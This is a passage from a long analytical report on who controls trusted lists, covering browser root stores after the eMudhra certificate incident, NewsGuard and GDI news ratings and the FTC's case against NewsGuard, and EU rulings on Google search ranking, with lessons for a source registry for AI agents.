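eMudhra (2026) announced on October 22 that it would leave the global website certificate business. Its chairman said the business brought in 1% of revenue and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny, Greig reports. India's technology ministry said it was investigating, but defended the company and accused some social media accounts of fear-mongering. The government's own cyber-security agency was meanwhile warning that attackers could use the keys to steal passwords and money. Eight days later eMudhra hired KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026).

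*The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, summarises the report that eMudhra filed with Mozilla on November 10. Three days earlier, the company had revoked eight more intermediates from the same ceremony, although their keys weren't weak. All sixteen keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer, outside the hardware that is supposed to protect them, so eMudhra couldn't show that it had followed its own rules. It gave the reason for revocation as "cessation of operation". A commenter asked why it hadn't said "key compromise", and had received no answer by November 14.

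The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk ended with the known weak keys. Chrome would reject certificates from the company's other root if their earliest log timestamp was after November 16, and keep accepting the rest. Microsoft was stricter and scheduled the removal of default trust in four eMudhra roots that same day.

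Log timestamps matter because an authority can write a false date on a certificate. WoSign, a Chinese authority that browser makers later removed, did this in 2016 to get round a ban on an outdated kind of signature. Other organisations issue the log timestamps, so an authority can't backdate them on its own.

Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the incident, was still open on November 10, with an eMudhra employee assigned to it. So there is no formal finding yet, although the browser makers' decisions have already settled the commercial outcome. The incident also seems to have affected bystanders. The record links to complaints that two Indian government websites no longer loaded securely. InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities, had to move to another authority and told its members to replace the affected certificates by the end of November 16.

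### Browser makers have the last word

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree many of their rules in a joint body, the CA/Browser Forum, but browser makers have more power. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to shorten the maximum life of a certificate to about a year. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. The authorities complied, since few websites would buy a certificate that didn't work on iPhones.

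Browser makers have used this power to protect people from a government. In 2019 Kazakhstan's internet providers told customers to install a state certificate that would let the government read their encrypted traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it.

Google's power is still uncomfortable because it makes the most popular browser, decides which authorities that browser accepts, and owns an authority, Google Trust Services, that competes with the ones it removes. There are some checks on this power. According to Chrome's notice about eMudhra, users and companies can override the restriction by choosing to trust the affected root themselves. Much of the argument about each authority also happens in public. Under the incident-reporting rules of CCADB, the database that root store operators share, authorities must answer questions within a week. But these rules don't apply to browser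 makers, who don't have to answer anyone.

### The European dispute over Article 45

The European Union has tried to take some of this power away from browser makers. Article 45 of its revised eIDAS regulation, a law on electronic identity that came into force in May 2024, requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that member states have approved, and to show users the legal identity of the site's owner. Browser makers can't impose further mandatory requirements on these certificates. Article 45a lets them take precautions if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach affecting an identified certificate, but they must notify the regulators. If the regulator decides that the certificate can keep its approved status, it will ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

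Supporters argue that a few mostly American companies shouldn't have a veto over European businesses that European law already supervises. They also think people should be able to see which company is behind a website. Chrome and Firefox moved company names out of the address bar in 2019, after Google's research found that users barely noticed when the names were missing. That is a fair reason for a designer to remove them, but it less clearly justifies Google making the choice for everyone in Europe.

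More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023, and Mozilla also campaigned against it. They feared that any member state could approve an authority that issued certificates for intercepting web traffic, and that browsers would have to accept those certificates throughout the EU. Each additional authority that browsers can't refuse also increases the risk, because a failure at any one authority can compromise the whole system.

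The final law partly addresses these concerns. According to a recital, the duty to recognise these certificates doesn't affect browser makers' freedom to protect encryption as they think best. European standards now also allow a website to use an ordinary certificate for encryption and link it to a second, state-approved one that only identifies the owner. If browsers keep the two roles separate in this way, a corrupt state-approved authority could put a false company name on a site but couldn't intercept its traffic by itself. The better reading of the law seems to be that browsers may do this, though recitals only guide interpretation and aren't binding on their own.

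The recent removals suggest which decisions the law would obstruct if browsers also had to accept state-approved certificates for encryption. Article 45a would not have stopped a browser from blocking eMudhra's weak keys within three hours, because the breach was beyond dispute and the certificates were easy to identify. Entrust and Netlock would have been much harder cases, because Google acted on years of poor conduct without pointing to a breach, and a national regulator might well have told it to wait for one.

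### What a registry of sources could borrow

A registry for AI agents could keep a public log of its decisions, and agents could refuse any change to the list that wasn't in the log. The log would have to record more than Certificate Transparency does. A certificate log exposes certificates that shouldn't exist, but the worry about gatekeeping is mostly that good sources are missing, and a log of listings wouldn't show a source that was never listed. So the registry would also need to log refusals and removals, with reasons. The two-person newsletter on drug side effects could then prove when and why it was turned down, and a researcher could count how often newsletters like it were refused.

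Cut-off dates like Chrome's could be useful when a source's reliability changes. After the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, a registry could have kept full trust in what the agency had published before the change and lowered it for anything newer. Agents would need independent timestamps, perhaps from a web archive, to tell old pages from new. The method is crude, because it would also lower trust in sound new outbreak figures, but it would still be better than choosing between full trust and none.

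Having several root stores has limited the damage from some failures. Microsoft's was the only major store to accept Fina. In 2014 an Indian state authority issued unauthorised certificates for Google's addresses, and most programs on Windows accepted them, including Chrome, which relied on Microsoft's list at the time. Firefox and Safari used their own lists, which didn't include that authority (Woodfield, 2014). Google then restricted the authority to certificates for a few Indian domains, much as Bondar's draft ties a source's warrant to one field.

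Saved copies of a trusted list can go out of date. eMudhra's weak intermediate certificates will remain dangerous for years in programs that saved an old list and never replaced it. A registry could avoid this by making agents look up each source as they need it, or by giving every copy an expiry date. Live lookups would let the registry's operator correct a mistake everywhere within an hour, but also silence a newspaper just as quickly, a risk that web certificates illustrate less well. Copies that expire after a week or so would slow down both, which may be a sensible compromise for news but a poor one for medicines.

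### Where the comparison breaks down

Wayne's eight signatures proved that outsiders could obtain eMudhra's keys, though the company, its government and its customers could still disagree about how serious the problem was. An authority's everyday work is nearly as easy to check, since a pharmacy either can or can't put a random value on its own website. No equivalent test exists for whether a newspaper is reliable. Two careful people can read the same hundred articles and disagree about which errors matter or whether a headline was misleading.

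How easily outsiders can check an operator's accusations affects how much power the operator of a trusted list can safely have. When Google says that an authority has issued a false certificate, anyone can look up the certificate in the logs, so Google would be caught quickly if it made the accusation up. If a registry removed a newspaper for unreliability, outsiders could read the stated reasons and still be unable to tell whether the judgement was honest or political. The Entrust case has some of this problem, because the individual lapses were on record but the conclusion that together they made Entrust untrustworthy was Google's opinion.

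A wrong removal is also much harder to recover from in a registry of news sources. When browsers drop a certificate authority, its customers can get a certificate elsewhere, often free and within minutes, and their readers may never notice. A newspaper removed from a registry can't replace its reputation that way. If most agents use that registry, the newspaper has to persuade the operator to reinstate it or do without the readers those agents would bring.

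## News ratings: disputes over who judges reliability

Companies that rate news outlets already make the kind of judgement a registry of sources for AI agents would need. The best known is NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists have rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018. Advertisers use its ratings to decide where to place ads, and AI companies can buy them to choose sources for their chatbots. Low-rated outlets on the right and the left accuse it of bias. In 2025 the US government began investigating NewsGuard, and the resulting lawsuit is still before a federal appeals court.

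### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria that add up to 100 points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
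| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. It concedes that this makes some scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. It tells users that any site scoring below 60 is unreliable.

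Because NewsGuard scores each criterion all or nothing, a single decision about false content can change a site's score substantially. An analyst judges whether the site's false stories are serious and frequent enough that visitors risk being misled on important topics. A site that fails on false content will often fail on responsible reporting too, because NewsGuard treats repeated falsehoods as a reason to fail both. A site that fails both loses 40 points. An otherwise perfect outlet would drop from 100 to 60, and one that had already lost five points for not naming its writers would drop to 55.

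A site can also fall below 60 without printing anything false. Suppose the two-person newsletter on drug side effects is always accurate, but its writers use pseudonyms (minus 5), name no editor (minus 5), don't say who pays for it (minus 7.5) and mix commentary with reporting (minus 12.5). If it has also published no corrections in the past year, it can lose another 12.5 points, which would leave it with 57.5. NewsGuard presumably reasons that every outlet makes mistakes, so one that never corrects any must be hiding them. That is fair for a daily newspaper but harsh for a newsletter that publishes twice a month. Readers may well want to know who funds the newsletter, but an agent with a cut-off at 60 uses only the total score, which combines funding disclosure with accuracy.

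Before NewsGuard publishes a failing mark, it asks the site for comment and includes the reply in a written explanation called a Nutrition Label. The label names the analyst and editors responsible. A publisher that still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard posts online. This process gives publishers much better protection than they have when a developer puts them on a private block list. But NewsGuard rules on complaints about its own work, and no outside body can overrule it.

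### From labels to filters

Individuals can pay $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows NewsGuard's scores next to links, but the ratings probably affect far more people through advertising. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), filed in its dispute with the government, cites an industry study which found that an average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites. No advertiser can read that many, and some end up paying for content they would never knowingly support. NewsGuard once reported that the insurer Geico, and through it Warren Buffett, had unintentionally become the largest advertiser on the Russian state site Sputnik News. NewsGuard therefore offers advertisers an "inclusion list" of approved sites. The default list includes Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and *National Review*, but not their conservative rival Newsmax.

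NewsGuard has also sold its ratings to AI companies. NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) describes a partnership that let Microsoft's assistant use the ratings to inform its answers. It isn't clear whether Copilot still uses them. The Daily Wire, a conservative critic of NewsGuard, reports in *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* that Microsoft removed references to NewsGuard from its website.

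In June 2026 NewsGuard launched its own chatbot, which answers questions about the news using only the roughly 12,000 sources that NewsGuard considers reliable, about a third of those it has rated. NewsGuard excludes a source if it promotes provably false claims, if a hostile foreign power runs it, or if it scores below 60. The rule on false claims matters because a site could fail on false content and still score 78.

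NewsGuard has long answered accusations of censorship by saying that it gives people context and doesn't block anything. That is true of its browser extension, but a chatbot that can't read a site because it scored 55 is blocking that site. The harm is small as long as the chatbot is one $6-a-month product among many.

The chatbot also complicates NewsGuard's independence. The company takes no fees from the publishers it rates, and its ethics policy forbids them. But according to NewsGuard (2026), it shares the chatbot's revenue equally with the publishers the chatbot cites, and some partners also get half the subscription revenue from readers they bring in. NewsGuard now relies on those partners to find it customers, which gives it a reason not to mark them down. Any publisher with a score near 60 also has more money at stake.

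NewsGuard promotes the chatbot with its own finding that leading AI models repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues criticised an earlier NewsGuard audit for not publishing its prompts and for scoring loosely, and the company sells a remedy for the problem it measures. The figure may still be roughly right, but it needs an independent check.

### The Global Disinformation Index's private list

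The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British nonprofit founded in 2018, also rates news sites for the advertising industry, but it keeps most of its results private. It supplies advertising companies with an "exclusion list" of sites it considers high-risk. Publishers can't look up their own ratings, and GDI doesn't routinely ask them for comment. GDI has argued that publishing the list would expose it to harassment and lawsuits and draw attention to the worst sites.

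In 2024 Freddie Sayers, the editor of the British opinion site UnHerd, said the site had been earning only 2% to 6% of the advertising revenue he would have expected for its audience. He learnt that this was because UnHerd was on the list only when an advertising agency asked GDI. GDI replied that UnHerd published anti-LGBT narratives and that it would not change the rating. According to Sayers, NewsGuard had given the same site 92.5 out of 100.

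NewsGuard looks for false claims, while GDI also counts "adversarial narratives" that may harm vulnerable groups or institutions, even if each fact in them is correct. An advertiser might reasonably want to avoid both. But an AI developer who bought GDI's list to keep falsehoods out of answers would also remove opinions, and would have no published explanation that might reveal the mistake.

GDI did publish one ranking of American outlets, in December 2022. All ten outlets it rated riskiest were right-leaning or libertarian. One was the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which GDI criticised largely for lacking published policies on matters such as fact-checking and reader comments. *Reason* is now one of the publishers working with NewsGuard's chatbot. Publishing even part of its work made GDI easier to challenge, and after criticism of the ranking, Microsoft's advertising business stopped using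 GDI's list.

### Whether the ratings are biased

The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has repeatedly compared NewsGuard's average scores for left- and right-leaning outlets, as classified by AllSides, and found gaps of about 25 points in favour of the left. NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical and points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. NewsGuard also has critics on the left. Consortium News sued it for defamation, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2025.

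None of this shows whether NewsGuard would treat two equally accurate outlets differently because of their politics. A gap in average scores could come from bias, from real differences in accuracy, or from the choice of outlets to compare. NewsGuard's three pairs rule out a policy of marking down every conservative site, but a biased rater could also produce such pairs. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence, since almost anyone with a low score will complain.

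*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) offers some evidence of a real difference. It found that Twitter users who shared pro-Trump hashtags linked to far more low-quality news sites than users who shared pro-Biden ones, even when panels of only Republicans had judged the sites' quality. The study measured which sites people share, so it doesn't show that any particular score is right, but its results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to liberal raters.

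Researchers could test NewsGuard directly by giving its analysts articles without the outlets' names, as Khan and colleagues did with AI models, and seeing whether the scores changed. They would also need to choose the articles at random, because analysts can only find false claims in the stories they check. An analyst who examined conservative sites more closely would find more errors there, even while judging every story fairly. Nobody seems to have published such a test of NewsGuard.

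### Why agreement between raters proves little

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. The sets wouldn't match so well if the ratings were mostly personal taste or noise. The study also combined the six sets into one covering 11,520 websites.

But raters can agree because they share a bias. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a site's true quality, a bias that all the raters share, and an error of the rater's own, all unrelated to one another. The correlation between two raters is then

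$$r=\frac{V+B}{V+B+E},$$

where *V*, *B* and *E* measure how much quality, shared bias and individual error vary across sites. Raising *B* raises the correlation, so a shared prejudice makes the raters look more reliable. Journalists who trained in similar newsrooms could easily share one. Some rating sets also copy from others, like the second certifier in Goldman's calculation. The Iffy Index, a widely used list of unreliable sites, takes its entries from another rater, Media Bias/Fact Check.

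A high correlation across all sites can also hide a lot of disagreement about the contested ones. Everyone agrees that Reuters is better than a site that invents miracle cures, and such easy comparisons push the correlation up. Suppose there is no shared bias and two raters correlate at 0.8 overall, which means that *E* is a quarter of *V*. Among contested sites in the middle, suppose the standard deviation of true quality is only a third as large, so that its variance is *V*/9. The correlation there is

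$$\frac{V/9}{V/9+V/4}=\frac{4}{13}\approx 0.31.$$

The raters would agree well about the whole web and poorly about the sites that people actually argue over, such as UnHerd and *Reason*.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether one rater scores sites lower overall than another. If one rater gave every site 20 points less than another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but an agent that required a score of at least 60 and used the stricter rater would exclude every site the other had scored from 60 to 79. A developer choosing a rater should therefore compare which sites each would exclude.

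### Labels that people ignore

Aslett and colleagues (2022) tested whether ratings change what people read, in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*. In 2020 they randomly assigned some Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put credibility labels in their search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing data from 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. The labels didn't make people better at recognising false claims about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement either. The researchers reported only suggestive evidence of an improvement among those who read the most misinformation.

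Ratings can make more difference to AI agents than they did to people in the experiment, who could see a warning and click anyway. A site that would lose 2% of its readers to a mistaken warning label would lose every reader who would have come through an agent if the agent blocked it because of that label. Enforcing ratings increases the benefit of correct ones and the harm of wrong ones by the same amount.

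The average effect may also have been small because most people rarely visit unreliable sites, which leaves little to improve. This would partly apply to agents, since a filter won't change an answer that already relies on good sources. But agents also search for obscure claims that few reliable outlets cover, and Alyukov and colleagues found that when chatbots cited the Pravda network, it was mostly on those topics. A filter would do more for such searches than a label did in an ordinary person's news feed.

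Advertising is a closer comparison to AI agents than the browser extension is, because advertisers' software applies ratings automatically. UnHerd's readers could see the site and judge it for themselves, but GDI's list cost UnHerd most of the advertising income it expected.

### The government's campaign, from records demand to appeals court

In November 2024 two Republican officials attacked NewsGuard. In a letter to technology companies, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused it of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in violation of antitrust law. President Trump later appointed both men to lead their agencies.

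On May 20, 2025, Ferguson's FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered all documents about the company's ratings and the identities of its customers. By January, NewsGuard had held ten meetings with FTC staff and handed over more than 40,000 pages. NewsGuard says complying cost more than 28% of what it earned from the advertising services under investigation.

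The FTC was also reviewing a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG). *A First Amendment Win*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes how the FTC broadened a condition for approving the merger. The first draft did not cover NewsGuard's ratings. Newsmax then filed a 14-page comment asking the FTC to include them, and the final order of September 26, 2025 did. Under the order, the merged company may not rely on services that assess "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard says this wording effectively bars Omnicom from using its services.

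NewsGuard petitioned the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand for records and sued the agency on February 6. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that represents NewsGuard, asked the court to stop the investigation and the merger condition. The FTC rejected the petition in March.

In April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms it called "materially identical" to Omnicom's. Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the FTC, reports that eight Republican-led states joined the settlement. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* notes that the agencies may consider a media company's political viewpoint at a client's direction. An advertiser can still ask for NewsGuard or GDI ratings, so Techdirt goes a little too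 far in saying that the agencies agreed not to use them.

According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC dropped its demand on April 16 because the settlement had removed the need for the records. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made the damage worse by spreading the restrictions to more agencies. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused a preliminary injunction, an order that would have protected NewsGuard during the case. NewsGuard's lawyer told the Tracker that the judge found no proof of irreparable harm. The judge did not decide whether the FTC had broken the law, and NewsGuard can ask for an injunction again.

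NewsGuard appealed immediately. On October 6, 2026, judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger condition had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

### Collusion or retaliation

The FTC's case is about competition. Advertising agencies are supposed to compete, and one way is to offer clients different judgements about where to advertise. If agencies agree on which sites to avoid, those sites can't get advertising from a rival agency's clients. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the FTC was investigating whether more than a dozen media and advertising groups had illegally colluded to boycott content that critics called hateful, false or misleading. The groups included trade bodies and another news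 rater, Ad Fontes Media.

NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalism and that the FTC punished it for them. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court said it isn't the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. NewsGuard (2026) also argues that Ferguson's own statements show the FTC's motive, quoting him as saying in April 2025 that the agency's coercive power could make online publishers "do what we say". *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the FTC denies its investigation was retaliatory and accuses NewsGuard of misrepresenting Ferguson's remarks.

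Both could be partly right, because agencies might have colluded and the FTC might still have pursued NewsGuard for its opinions. No court has tested the collusion theory against the agencies that settled, and the theory requires an agreement among them. If four agencies independently buy the same ratings because they are cheap and easy to defend, they may have done nothing illegal, though the effect on a low-rated site is the same. AI developers could converge on one list in the same way, and antitrust law would be a poor tool for stopping them.

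The restrictions also go further than an anti-collusion rule needs to, because they stop an agency from using reliability ratings by default even if it acts alone. A regulator worried about coordination could have banned agencies from sharing lists or agreeing on standards. Lawyers sometimes write settlements more broadly than the original offence to stop companies from evading them. But these settlements single out judgements about the accuracy and ethics of news, and the FTC widened the first one after a low-rated outlet asked it to. That is the best evidence for NewsGuard's account, stronger than anything Ferguson posted on X.

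The exception that lets clients choose has some merit. A default list shared by several large agencies has a lot of power, and requiring each advertiser to ask for it lets whoever is paying decide. The problem is that the FTC requires this for ratings of news reliability in particular, after its chair had publicly accused the leading rater of favouring the left.

Courts have taken the retaliation argument seriously in a related case. The FTC sent a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing next to antisemitic posts on X. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked that demand as probable retaliation. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that a divided D.C. Circuit panel left the block in place that October, though the majority stressed the case's "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts". Media Matters still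 faced the demand when it asked for protection, whereas NewsGuard no longer faced one by the time Judge Friedrich ruled. The remaining restrictions apply to other companies, which presumably makes NewsGuard's own losses harder to prove.

### Raters under pressure

A rater with too much influence can mistakenly harm an accurate publisher. Published criteria, a right of reply and competing raters offer some protection against this, but they help much less against a government, which can put pressure directly on a rater's customers. The FTC imposed terms on four large advertising groups, and NewsGuard lost much of its market for default ratings as a result, although the agency never changed a NewsGuard score or ordered the company to stop publishing.

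Governments can also influence raters with money. GDI once received US State Department funding, and NewsGuard sold government agencies data on foreign disinformation, though it says it has signed no US government contract since 2021. Conservative critics cited these payments as evidence that officials had outsourced censorship. Buying data about Russian propaganda is very different from ordering a low score for an American newspaper, but a rater that relied on such contracts would have reason not to offend the officials who renew them. Under Trump the pressure became punitive. In December 2025 the State Department barred Clare Melford, GDI's chief executive, from entering the United States, accusing her and four other Europeans of trying to censor Americans.

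A registry of sources for AI agents would be exposed to both kinds of pressure. Its operator could refuse government money and publish its accounts, but it would still depend on customers for income. If a few AI companies supplied most of that income, a regulator with power over their mergers could ask for the same condition the FTC obtained from Omnicom. A registry with hundreds of smaller customers would be harder to deprive of income, but it would still have to pay lawyers to answer a demand like the one NewsGuard received.

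Attacks on raters that publish their work may also push AI companies towards secrecy. NewsGuard names its analysts, publishes its criteria and posts the complaints it receives, which made it easier to investigate. A developer that wanted to filter out unreliable sites without provoking a regulator could keep its list secret. Publishers on that list would be in UnHerd's position, but with no advertising agency to ask on their behalf.

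## Search ranking: disputes over fairness to publishers

A search engine can keep readers away from a publisher by ranking its pages low enough, even if it doesn't block them. Publishers have fought Google over ranking for more than twenty years, in courts and before regulators. They have won some rights that they generally lack against developers of AI agents, such as notice of rule changes and a route of appeal. The newest of these rights come from a British requirement that takes effect on December 17, 2026, and also covers the AI answers in Google Search.

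### Buried without a ban

In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating a Google ranking policy after seeing signs that it pushed some publishers' commercial pages so far down the results that they were effectively invisible, according to The Current's *EU probes Google over alleged search bias against publishers* (2025). The pages stayed in Google's index, so Google could truthfully say it had not banned them, and someone who searched for an exact headline could probably still find them.

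When a page drops in Google's results, Google may have penalised it, changed how much some signal counts, or found better pages elsewhere, and the publisher often can't tell which. Google notifies the site's owner when a human reviewer imposes a penalty, which it calls a manual action, but not when an algorithm moves the page down. Even a small drop can hide a page from an AI agent that opens only the first few results.

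### Opinion or service

American courts have mostly treated ranking as opinion. The leading early case involved Search King, an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on other people's websites and set prices partly by PageRank, the score out of ten that Google then displayed for each page. In 2002 Search King's score fell from 8 to 4, and the company sued, saying Google had cut the score to punish it. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003, even though it accepted that Google might have acted deliberately. The court reasoned that nobody can prove a page's relative importance true or false, so PageRank was an opinion protected by the First Amendment.

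The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the decision NewsGuard cited against the FTC. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting large social media companies' moderation of posts. The majority wrote that choosing and ordering other people's posts is expression, much like a newspaper editor's work, but it sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling. The majority was discussing feeds such as Facebook's, not search engines, and it did not decide whether the same reasoning covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

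Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the protection might be weaker if a company handed its moderation decisions to an AI tool. Her doubt matters for AI agents. A developer that writes "prefer medical regulators" into an agent's instructions is expressing a view about sources, but if a model favors CNN over Fox News because of something in its training data, it is harder to say whose opinion that is.

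The other legal view is that ranking is a service whose provider owes fair treatment to the businesses that depend on it. Its supporters can point out that an editor's opinion does little damage when readers have many editors to choose from, while a hotel that Google ranks on page three has no comparable search engine to turn to. But no neutral order exists. Some page has to come first, and a judge or official who dictated which one would be doing the ranking. European and British regulators therefore let Google choose the order but forbid it to rank pages for certain reasons.

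The two views conflict more over ranking than over explanations. The Florida and Texas laws also required companies to explain why they had removed posts, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether that duty unduly burdened expression. An American law that required developers to rank sources neutrally would probably fail in court, but one that only required them to tell a website it was on a block list would have a better chance.

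### Europe's decision on Google's own services

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined it €460 million (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million was for a separate breach in Google's app store.

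The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) names services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. The games include a version of solitaire that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire". PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search*, a trade-press account of the 153-page text, explains that the Commission applied a test with three steps:

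1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and shows it on the results page.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Google gives its own service more prominence, for example through pictures, filters or a place at the top.

Most of the argument was about the first step. Google said that a search engine may answer in any format, so a box of hotel prices is just another search result. The Commission replied that a box becomes a separate service if people can filter and compare offers in it with a view to buying, or if Google fills it from a pool of sources chosen in advance instead of searching, in principle, all websites. The sports results counted as a separate service under the second condition because most of the data came from a particular group of licensed suppliers.

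The Commission did not have to show that Google's conduct had harmed anyone, because the DMA bans the conduct itself. That makes enforcement easier, but the decision is therefore not evidence of how many readers or customers the rival sites lost.

Google's turnover in 2025 was about €357 billion, so the fine amounts to roughly eleven hours of it. The threat of further penalties matters more. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, after which it could adopt another decision imposing up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay:

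$$0.05\times\frac{€356.5\text{ billion}}{365}\approx €49\text{ million a day}.$$

At that rate, ten days of delay would cost more than the fine.

Google could either give similar services from other companies the same prominence as its own or remove the special treatment. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro eu fine kills search* (2026) reported that Google rejected the finding the same day and said it was considering an appeal.

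The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, or AI Mode, its conversational search. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, and the European Commission says talks on this will continue. PPC Land argues that the reasoning would easily extend to them. On the Commission's logic, an AI answer that Google assembled mostly from licensed news feeds might count as a separate service, as the sports box did. The Commission would still have to identify similar services from other companies on the results page and show that Google favoured its own.

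### Whether the remedy made search worse

On September 8, 2026, Google introduced new results pages in Europe. For searches about hotels, flights or restaurants, one specialised search engine such as Booking.com now appears at the top, followed by two others with less detail. Individual hotels and airlines come below, without real-time prices. In the Reuters report *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, Foo quotes Google executive Nick Fox as saying that the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans". Google called them the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history.

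Google measured the effects of the changes itself. It told Reuters that it had tested them on millions of Europeans, who were dissatisfied and had to retype their queries. It also said that earlier DMA changes had cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Google's *An update on our compliance with the DMA* describes a 2024 test in which it removed some hotel features in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. People took longer to find hotels, and more of them gave up. Hotels lost over 10% of their traffic while traffic to intermediary sites stayed about the same, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (2026).

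Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, writes that Google's warning about EU search may be fair but nobody outside the company can verify it. Search Engine Roundtable finds it odd that Google treats lost website traffic and repeated searches as signs of poor quality, because Google's own AI Overviews and AI Mode also reduce website traffic and increase searches.

A results page without current prices is plausibly less convenient, but the hotels' lost traffic is evidence of who gained and lost, not of the page's quality. Google also chose a design that took prices away from hotels, although the Commission would have accepted one that gave rival services the same features as Google's own. Google would probably answer that giving everyone the same features would clutter the page. An independent team could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen people the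 old or new page, asking them to find a suitable room, and comparing how long they took and what they paid.

The new page is fairer to Booking.com and possibly worse for a family hotel that used to get bookings directly. A duty of fair ranking therefore needs to specify which parties it protects. The DMA's rule against self-preferencing compares Google's services with similar services run by other companies, and the hotel doesn't run such a service.

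### Site reputation abuse

Google's site reputation policy is a better test of fairness to publishers, because it targeted a real form of manipulation. Search engines tend to rank a page higher if it belongs to a well-regarded website, so outsiders have a reason to pay such websites to host their pages. In Google's example, a payday-loan scammer pays a respected site to publish the scammer's content, and readers take it for the site's own. Google says it introduced the policy in 2024 after users complained of spammy results.

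A page made by a third party breaks the policy if it is on the site mainly to exploit the site's ranking. Search Engine Roundtable dates the first American penalties to May 2024, and its article *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) describes a wave of them in Europe in January 2025.

Many newspapers also earn ordinary business income from discount vouchers, product reviews and sponsored articles, which outside firms often supply. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes Richard Reeves of the Association of Online Publishers, who says one publisher dropped its outside voucher suppliers and brought the work in-house as soon as Google announced the policy. Google penalised it anyway, and its voucher traffic never recovered. Reeves also complains that Google counts freelancers as third parties, so publishers don't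 know how much freelance work is safe. Using freelancers doesn't in itself break a rule against exploiting a site's ranking, but publishers can't see how Google decides what a page is mainly for.

On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google's anti-spam policy treats publishers fairly. The Commission said the policy appears to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content," according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google replied in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied. News Media Europe, an association of publishers, disagreed in *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), saying that the policy exists to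 protect Google's own ranking systems.

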